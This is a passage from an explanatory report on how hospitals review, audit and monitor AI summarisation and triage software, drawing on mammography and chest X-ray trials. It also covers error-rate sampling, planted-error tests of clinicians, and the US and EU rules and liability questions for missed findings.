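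The participants were not experts and the LLMs are old, so the percentages do not carry over to doctors. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an LLM had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not. A doctor who has examined the patient or treated them for years often has such knowledge. An emergency physician who reads the summary before meeting the patient has only the record, which the summariser and the checker have already processed.

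## Reviewing only some cases and auditing samples

If doctors cannot check every summary carefully, a hospital can concentrate their time on some of them. In selective review, clinicians see only the cases or findings that a rule or a risk estimate selects. A rule might select every patient about to receive contrast dye. A risk estimate scores each case, and clinicians see those above a threshold. Nobody looks at the rest, so errors among them stay hidden unless the hospital also runs a sample audit, in which people fully check a random sample of cases to estimate the system's error rate.

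### How a threshold divides the cases

The effect of a threshold depends on how well the software separates patients who have a finding from those who don't:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the finding.

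Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have an important finding, such as a lung nodule that nobody has followed up. Software with a sensitivity of 95% flags 9.5 of the 10 on average and misses 0.5. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 99 of the other 990 patients. Clinicians then review about 109 cases instead of 1,000, and 9 or 10 of the flagged patients have the finding, a positive predictive value of 8.8%.

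Lowering the threshold catches more findings but raises more false alarms. The table uses assumed values for three thresholds and allows five minutes per review.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases to review | Positive predictive value | Findings missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 98% | 28 | 29% | 2 | 2.3 hours |
| Medium | 95% | 90% | 109 | 8.8% | 0.5 | 9 hours |
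| Low | 99% | 60% | 406 | 2.4% | 0.1 | 34 hours |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds almost 300 reviews and finds 0.4 more cases, or about 740 reviews per additional case. That many reviews may be worthwhile to find an early cancer but hardly to find a mildly raised cholesterol level.

The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every true finding they see. If they dismissed a fifth of the true findings flagged at the medium threshold, they would lose 1.9, almost four times as many as the software misses. This is a real danger when more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

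Selective review saves time only if clinicians skip the unflagged cases. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they must determine which detections are true. For radiologists who read every scan anyway, checking the flags is extra work.

Software can also use its own uncertainty to select cases for review. Health Imaging describes a system that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when its confidence is too low to rule out a suspicious finding. Its developers, some from the Berlin company Vara, tested it on about 1.2 million past examinations. This works only if the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A model that overlooks a tumour may classify the image as normal with high confidence.

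A ranking can also set the order of cases without excluding any. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital for disadvantaged patients that used a free AI model, Mirai, to speed up evaluation for the women most likely to have cancer. A false negative in this workflow delays a patient's review but does not prevent it.

### One radiologist or two in the MASAI trial

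The strongest evidence for selective review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% less reading. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

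Sánchez reports that the trial's early safety check, done after the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of that interval is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the same result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but this difference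 could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, although Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive ones.

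MASAI supports replacing two readers with one for most women. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram. It also cannot separate the effects of the triage and the marks, because the AI group had both.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial that applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, software classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

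OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial of an AI strategy in which software cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%) without a radiologist reading them. The strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also recalled about 220 more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%), which failed the trial's standard for recalls.

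Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of them: 11 in examinations that the software had cleared, or about one in every 1,800 cleared examinations, and 13 in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support. Measured against the 252 known cancers, the software's triage had a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 64.1%. Its sensitivity was close to that in the 1,000-patient example, but its lower specificity left 36% of cases to read instead of 11%.

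The 11 missed cancers are a minimum, because the trial could not count cancers that both strategies missed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) also cites a retrospective analysis of 30,724 examinations from Norway, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, which it calls the first of its kind. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different use of AI. Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use AI and still read the mammograms. The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but it provides little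 evidence about mammograms that nobody reads.

Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed that radiologists read only the breast images that AI flags. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and deaths. The Spanish results give little support to such a sweeping prediction for this task, but they come from a single screening unit where two radiologists read every flagged case. Most US programmes use one radiologist.

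### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

Researchers have studied the same idea for chest X-rays, which can show many different problems. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective. The table shows results from five of the studies, calculated from the counts in the review.

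| Setting | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Share of abnormal X-rays that the software cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Korean health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Indian sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

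The last two columns lead to opposite conclusions about which software is safest. The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. The Danish software missed fewer than one in 100 abnormal X-rays, but so many of the patients were ill that one in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a smaller example from an emergency department, where the AI missed one of only four cases of collapsed lung, yet 99.7% of the X-rays without an alert showed no collapsed lung. A vendor's claim that "99.9% of cleared cases are normal" therefore means little unless the hospital knows how common abnormal cases are.

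Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. They work for Moscow's health department or other Russian state institutions, and the largest real-world study in their review is Vasilev's own. It reported 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms in 575,549 X-rays. Those counts are doubtful because they imply that 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, while the review gives a range of 1% to 20% for such examinations.

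Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In the Danish study, their routine reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for the AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 93.5% and 99.8%. Radiologists may leave minor findings out of a report on purpose, so the second comparison is probably fairer. In another study of the same product, ChestLink, 426 of the X-rays that the software called normal had an abnormality in the clinician's report, but only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that these 15 made up 0.15% of the 9,821 X-rays that the software could have removed from the workload.

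Doctors do not agree on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that what is normal may differ between a healthy young person and an older patient with chronic lung disease. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who see only difficult cases may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like.

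*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a compromise used at a clinic in Singapore. Doctors there can act at once on X-rays that the AI labels normal, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. Radiologists report the flagged X-rays first, on the same day. This speeds up care and limits how long an error can last, but it doesn't reduce the amount radiologists have to read.

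### From one image to a whole record

A mammogram is a complete, standard input for one question, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually show whether the answer was right. A patient's record has none of these advantages. If a summary omits a reaction to contrast dye, nobody may find out until the patient reacts again. The risk score can also fail for the same reason as the summary, for example if both are missing the emergency note because it never arrived from the other hospital.

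Software also has to check each record for many findings, so false alarms accumulate. If it checks for *K* unrelated findings, each with a specificity of *s*, a patient with none of them has a chance of *s*^*K* of getting no flag. At a specificity of 99%, this chance is 90% for 10 findings, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100, so a system that checks for 100 findings would flag nearly two thirds of the patients who have none of them. To keep that share at 10%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Real findings are related, which changes the figures, but adding checks always adds false alarms.

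Selective review is more promising when it is limited to one narrow question about each record. Stanford's ChatEHR platform screens charts for infections after surgery, and Shah and colleagues describe the screen as deliberately high in sensitivity and low in specificity. A trained reviewer checks each flagged chart, and the target is for one in ten of them to show a true infection. That is close to the positive predictive value in the 1,000-patient example. To learn how many infections the screen misses, Stanford would also have to check a sample of the unflagged charts.

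Another narrow task for software is measuring calcium in the heart's arteries on chest CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Calcium deposits are a sign of narrowing arteries, so a high score can identify patients who might benefit from a cholesterol-lowering drug. The software produces one number with an established meaning, and a radiologist can check it by looking at the bright spots in the image. A hospital can choose a score above which it contacts the patient's doctor, but follow-up then depends on whether that doctor has time to act.

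### More findings than clinics can follow up

Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia developed AI to review MRI scans from the past year for possible neurological conditions, so that patients could return for care. Luis Taveras, Jefferson's chief digital and information officer, told a conference that the tool was finding many things worth checking but that the team was too small to handle them, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

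A single run over old scans can create a long queue. If a hospital runs software with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 scans, and 1% have the finding, it will flag 1,085 patients. A clinic with 20 free appointments a week would need more than a year to see them. If it saw them in random order, the 95 patients who have the finding would wait six months on average. Ranking patients by risk would shorten that average, though the last of the 95 could still wait much longer. If new scans add more than 20 flagged patients a week, the queue will keep growing.

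Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine raised the same problem with heart software that reads CT scans or ECGs. A flagged patient may need an ultrasound and then an appointment, and may have to wait for each. Stanford's Michael Pfeffer recommended calculating how many extra specialists a tool would require before switching it on. That calculation should be part of choosing the threshold, because a hospital that can follow up only 30 of every 1,000 patients gains little from a setting that flags 109.

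Selective review can also move work from one group of clinicians to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated replacing the second reader of British mammograms with Google's AI. Initial human readings fell by 46.4% and total reading time by about a third, but readings to settle disagreements rose by 60.3%. Some services let radiographers do only the initial readings, so a larger share of the remaining work would fall to scarcer staff.

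The problem is worse for healthy people who pay for whole-body screening. They have no symptoms to explain, so every finding is incidental (unrelated to the reason for the test), and few of the suspicious ones are likely to be serious. Even in the Spanish trial, which looked for one disease in one organ, about 87% of the women recalled under either strategy did not have cancer. A whole-body scan covers many organs, and adding a genome and 100 blood tests creates many more chances for false alarms.

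Finding a real abnormality can also do harm if the abnormality would never have caused trouble. A small, harmless nodule may lead to repeated scans, a biopsy and months of worry. When the clinic sends its results to the customer's primary care doctor, the doctor has to arrange follow-up or explain why none is necessary. The number of abnormalities that screening finds does not measure this work or whether patients live longer or better.

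### What 300 fully read charts can show

Sample audits look for errors that selective review leaves unseen. If a summary misses an important fact in a share *p* of charts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen charts contain no misses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true miss rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding no misses in an audit of 300 charts would be at most 4.9%. A hospital that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For an audit of *n* charts with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/*n*. If an audit of 300 charts finds three misses, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

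Most of the effort is reading, which takes about 3.9 hours for the median Wisconsin emergency chart. Reading a chart to answer a narrow question takes much less time. One of Stanford's automations saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day for a possible transfer. Shah and colleagues equate this to roughly four hours of work, or two minutes per chart.

| Charts without a miss | Upper limit for the miss rate | Time to read in full | Time at two minutes per chart |
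|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,170 hours | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11,700 hours | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 117,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The smallest full audit would take one person 29 weeks, and probably longer, because a few very long charts raise the average above the median. A second reader would double the staff time. Most hospitals could audit the 300 charts once, but not the 3,000.

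These limits also assume that the auditors find every miss. If they overlook half, an audit that finds no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 2%. Clinicians in one earlier study found only half of the labelled omissions, even in short documents. A two-minute check is presumably less thorough than a full reading, unless the fact has a fixed place in the record, as a coded allergy does.

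Rare findings need still larger samples. If 1% of patients have a finding, 300 random charts will include about three patients with it, far too few to measure sensitivity. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, an audit would need about 60 patients with the finding and no misses, which would require about 6,000 random charts. In the 1,000-patient example, auditors would have to read about 5,300 unflagged charts for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss.

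Hospitals can reduce the work by starting with patients they already know have the finding, such as those on an allergy clinic's list. Collecting 60 cases this way is easy, but they will be unusually well documented, so the software will probably do better on them than on a reaction that appears in one old note. Auditors can also take more charts from groups in which they expect errors, such as patients with very long records or scores just below the threshold, but they then have to weight the results to get an overall rate.

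For X-rays, an audit takes far less time, because a radiologist can read the whole image quickly. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal. This would measure the error rate and also keep radiologists in practice with normal images. They doubt that incident reports could replace such an audit, since clinicians rarely report problems with medical devices.

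### Planting errors to test reviewers

An audit measures the software's errors, but not whether doctors catch them. A hospital can measure that by planting errors in some summaries. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a hospital, the software might delete a known allergy from one summary in 50 and record whether the doctor notices. It would have to reveal the change as soon as the doctor signed, before anyone could act on the summary, and keep the altered version out of the patient's record.

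If 2% of summaries contained planted errors, doctors would encounter 100 such summaries in every 5,000, and the hospital would know about every one. If doctors caught 30 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be roughly 21% to 40%.

Hospitals can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones there are. If doctors catch a share *c* of the planted errors and report *n* real ones, the total number of real errors is about *n*/*c*. For example, if they catch 30% of planted omissions and report 12 real omissions, there were probably about 40, and 28 got through. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Hospitals should therefore base planted errors on those found in earlier audits, and include omissions as well as false statements.

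Doctors may resent the tests or spend time on errors that don't exist, and a technical failure could leave a false summary in use. The tests would also make errors more common, which might keep doctors more alert, but the measured detection rate would then no longer apply to wards without such tests. Using separate test records would be safer but less realistic.

### When the software or the patients change

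An audit describes the software and patients at the time of the sample. If a hospital reads six charts a week, it will need almost a year to reach 300, and the vendor may replace the LLM in the meantime. Charts from before and after such a change cannot be validly combined to estimate a single error rate.

Software can also become less accurate when the patients or equipment change, even if the software itself does not. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services without letting it influence care. They had set the AI's recall threshold using images from 2016. In 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

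The problem showed up quickly in the recall rate because every case counts towards that rate. A loss of sensitivity would have taken much longer to notice. There were 73 cancers among the 9,266 cases, so a service that screens 1,000 women a week would see about eight cancers a week. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the number detected each week would drop from about seven to between five and six, which is well within normal variation.

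Vara says its monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if the values go outside set limits. A similar fallback for summaries would be harder, since a hospital cannot suddenly give every doctor four hours per chart. The hospital could still return to an earlier version of the software or switch the summaries off.

Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet have developed AEGIS, a framework for evaluating updates to medical AI models. They published it in October 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. AEGIS applies criteria set in advance to approve each new version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review, or reject it. A separate alarm can trigger a check of the version already in use, because rejecting an update does not make the old version safe. The researchers tried AEGIS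 on a model that detects sepsis in past intensive-care data and on one that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. It supports decisions by manufacturers, who still have to follow the usual approval procedures.

Both of those tasks have a fairly clear right answer. To apply this approach to summaries, a hospital would need to agree on the key facts in a fixed set of charts and compare versions fact by fact. If the old version misses 50 of 1,000 key facts and the new one misses 30, the update looks like an improvement. But if the old version included 20 of those 30 facts, and most of those 20 are drug reactions, the hospital should refer the update for clinical review.

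The fixed charts can become outdated too. Stanford periodically re-extracts the data for some of its test patients and compares it with the original version, according to Shah and colleagues. This can reveal a broken connection or a change in how clinicians write their notes, even if the LLM hasn't changed.

### An average error rate and one patient

Even a precise error rate is an average over many patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients have short charts and a miss rate of 0.2%, while the other 10% have very long charts and a miss rate of 8.2%. The overall rate is 1%. A doctor who applies that rate to a patient with a very long chart will underestimate the risk about eightfold. An audit of 300 random charts would include only about 30 of the long ones and probably find two or three misses among them, too few to estimate the miss rate for long charts reliably.

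Hospitals can report separate rates for groups such as patients with long charts or outside records, if they audit enough summaries from each group. These rates help a doctor decide how much to rely on a summary, but they cannot identify which summaries are faulty. At a rate of 8.2%, about eight of every 100 summaries have such misses, and those eight may look just as good as the rest.

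## Legal duties and liability for a missed finding

An audit measures a hospital's average error rate, but a court has to decide whether someone should pay for harm to one patient. Device regulation governs what a developer may sell and how the product must support its user. Negligence law determines who must compensate a patient harmed because nobody acted on a finding. Neither requires a doctor to read every word of a long record, but both rely on the doctor's ability to check the software's output.

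### The US test for exempt software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

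1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

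The FDA's current interpretation dates from 29 January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces it. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

The first condition excludes software that analyses CT, MRI or pathology images or interprets genetic data. The FDA treats even a list of variants that a laboratory has already filtered for links to disease as a "pattern", so software that recommends treatments from such a list is a device. But a written report on the same data counts as medical information, so software can propose a summary of a radiologist's written findings without meeting device requirements. It becomes a device if it also measures a nodule in the image.

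Measurement frequency also matters. A single potassium value is medical information, whereas hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings from the EHR form a pattern.

In the 71 GB cancer record, the genome, slides, scans and intensive-care waveforms make up about 99% of the bytes, and software that analyses any of them is a medical device. Software that analyses only the notes and laboratory results, which total 2.7 MB, can be exempt. This gives developers a reason to build summarisers that read only text.

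### Whether a summary of an unreadable record could pass

The FDA would probably not regulate a text summary that makes no recommendations. It lists "patient data reports and summaries" among its examples of exempt functions, and the fourth condition for exemption concerns the basis for recommendations, which such a summary does not make. Vendors might also use a separate exemption for electronic patient records, which covers software that displays the equivalent of a paper chart. That exemption excludes software meant to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment, and selecting 20 facts from 58,000 words is arguably analysis.

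The fourth condition matters more if the summary adds advice, such as "consider a repeat CT scan". The FDA recommends that such software identify its inputs, describe how the developer built and tested it, and show which expected data are missing. The inputs should not omit material information. One example in the guidance is a program that uses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its decisions are not urgent and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, but it is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information from the record it used or which variables influenced the result, and knows too little about the data behind it.

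The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. It cites automation bias, including the failure to act when the software gives no prompt. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the US law firm Covington, notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time-critical".

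The same reasoning could apply to long records. A doctor with five minutes to review a 58,000-word record cannot check what the summary left out, even if the patient's condition is not urgent. But the FDA ties the time limit to the urgency of the decision, not to the length of the record. The statutory test also depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so a vendor that supplies source links and tells doctors to verify everything can argue that it meets the condition, even if few doctors open the links. Software that summarizes a record too long to read could therefore pass the legal test without giving the doctor a real chance of finding an omission.

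The FDA has not settled how it will treat LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it calls neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes to assess risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The paper does not specify which generative functions count as devices. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. This matters for summaries because omissions are hard to count before or after sale.

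RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments. Formal rules could take years, as they did after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI in 2019. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which suggests that US hospitals are using LLM summarisers that the FDA has not reviewed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with the human reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires providers, meaning developers, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

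- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover competence and authority well, but neither mentions time, though a court might read it into "support". Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since planted errors misled even the physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial. The requirement that oversight be *effective* is more demanding and, read strictly, would oblige the developer of a summariser to show that doctors can find serious omissions under realistic conditions.

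Article 14 applies to a summariser only if the software is high-risk. Medical software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to certify it. The law usually requires this for software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. A summariser sold for that purpose is therefore probably high-risk, while one sold as an administrative aid may not be.

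The provider's description of the product has mattered more since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The regulation's preamble says that a system is not a safety component if its purpose, as defined by its provider, is solely to assist users or improve efficiency. This exclusion does not cover a summariser that is itself a medical device, but it gives providers another reason to advertise saved time instead of better decisions.

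The amendment also postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Hospitals and developers therefore do not have to comply with Article 14 for a summariser in December 2026. Organisations already have a duty to support AI literacy among staff, but the amendment weakened it. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and now have to take measures to support its development.

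Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to keep AI medical devices within the AI Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). When members of the European Parliament considered the same change, the campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. The July amendment left the requirements in place. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, says member states' governments prevailed over the Parliament on this point.

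A separate reform of device law has now reopened the question. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements found in both laws and to have the Commission write rules specific to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the governments begin.

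### A lung nodule that the summary left out

Suppose that three years ago a radiologist reported a 7-millimetre lung nodule on a CT scan taken after a car accident and recommended another scan within a year. Nobody arranged it. The patient, a former smoker, now sees a new primary care doctor about a cough. The AI summary omits the nodule, and the doctor relies on it and treats the patient for bronchitis. A year later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread.

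In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. The doctor's duty and the patient's illness are clear, so the dispute would be about breach and causation.

Courts compare the doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent doctor in the same circumstances, usually with the help of expert witnesses. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view withstands logical analysis. Few experts would testify that a careful doctor reads 58,000 words before treating a cough, but many would testify that, when the patient is a former smoker, a careful doctor looks for earlier chest scans, which takes about a minute. Not looking for them would hardly be negligent if the patient had come with a sprained ankle.

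The US judge Learned Hand expressed this trade-off in a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose one summary in 1,000 omits a finding and thereby causes a loss of $500,000, so the expected loss is $500 per summary. At $150 an hour, the 3.9 hours needed to read the median emergency chart cost $585, more than the reading could save. A one-minute search of the imaging reports costs $2.50. If it caught only a tenth of these omissions, it would save $50. Courts in medical cases usually rely on professional practice instead of this calculation, but the two lead to the same result here.

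The doctor's legal position also depends on the EHR's activity logs, which can show whether the doctor opened the old CT report or clicked a source link. Approving the summary could also look like proof that the doctor checked it, even if they didn't. This is how a reviewer becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Causation may be the doctor's best defence, but courts have disagreed about it. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and Washington State's Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis of lymphoma had reduced a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Britain's House of Lords rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have been cured anyway. Courts that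 compensate for a lost chance often award a proportional share of full damages. If full damages were $1 million, a loss of 14 percentage points would be worth $140,000.

The new doctor would also be liable only for the delay after the visit. Whoever failed to arrange the repeat scan caused the earlier delay, but the deadline for suing them may have passed. The veterans' hospital study found that such lapses were common before AI.

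A hospital or clinic is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, and it can also be negligent itself. For example, it may have set a two-year date limit that removed the CT report, scheduled visits too short for physicians to check the summary, or introduced the software without testing it for omissions. It could instead have shown the date range on the screen and run a separate search for nodules that still needed follow-up.

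A hospital that audits its AI summaries might worry that the results could later be used as evidence that it knew of the danger. US law protects some internal quality reviews from disclosure, though the rules vary by state. Avoiding audits is risky too, because a patient can argue that a careful hospital would have tested the software.

The patient could sue the developer of the summary software for negligence or for selling a defective product. Every summary leaves things out, so a single omission does not prove a defect. The patient would need stronger evidence, such as proof that the developer knew its software often dropped old radiology findings, or that a feasible design would have kept them. The developer could have measured omissions on long charts, published the rate and warned hospitals about particular weaknesses.

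US law gives developers several defences. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product". Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, and a summariser's developer would point to its instruction to verify every summary. The contract may also require the hospital to pay for claims. If the developer built its product on another company's LLM, each may blame the other. As Covington explains, the FDA's position in its discussion paper is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, but this regulatory principle does not settle who pays damages.

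The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon put European patients in a stronger position. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not make every omission a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, so a summariser sold earlier stays under the older rules. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

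### What mock jurors decided

There is little case law on AI summaries, so experiments with mock jurors are some of the best evidence of how a US jury might react. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied the description of the AI. The table shows how many participants judged that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

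| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the cases it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |

Overruling a correct AI increased the share who sided with the patient by 13 to 17 percentage points, compared with not using AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, because the small differences from the group without AI could be due to chance. Information about the AI's error rate clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. The differences in the cancer case were in the same direction but could also be due to chance.

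The doctor in the nodule case most resembles the radiologist whose AI also missed the cancer. But that radiologist could see the tumour in the image, while the doctor saw only a summary, so jurors might be more lenient with the doctor. They might instead be harsher if a lawyer showed them the CT report and explained that opening it takes seconds. The participants read a short description on their own, without the expert witnesses or deliberation of a real trial, so the percentages do not predict verdicts.

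In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not bring the same advantage.

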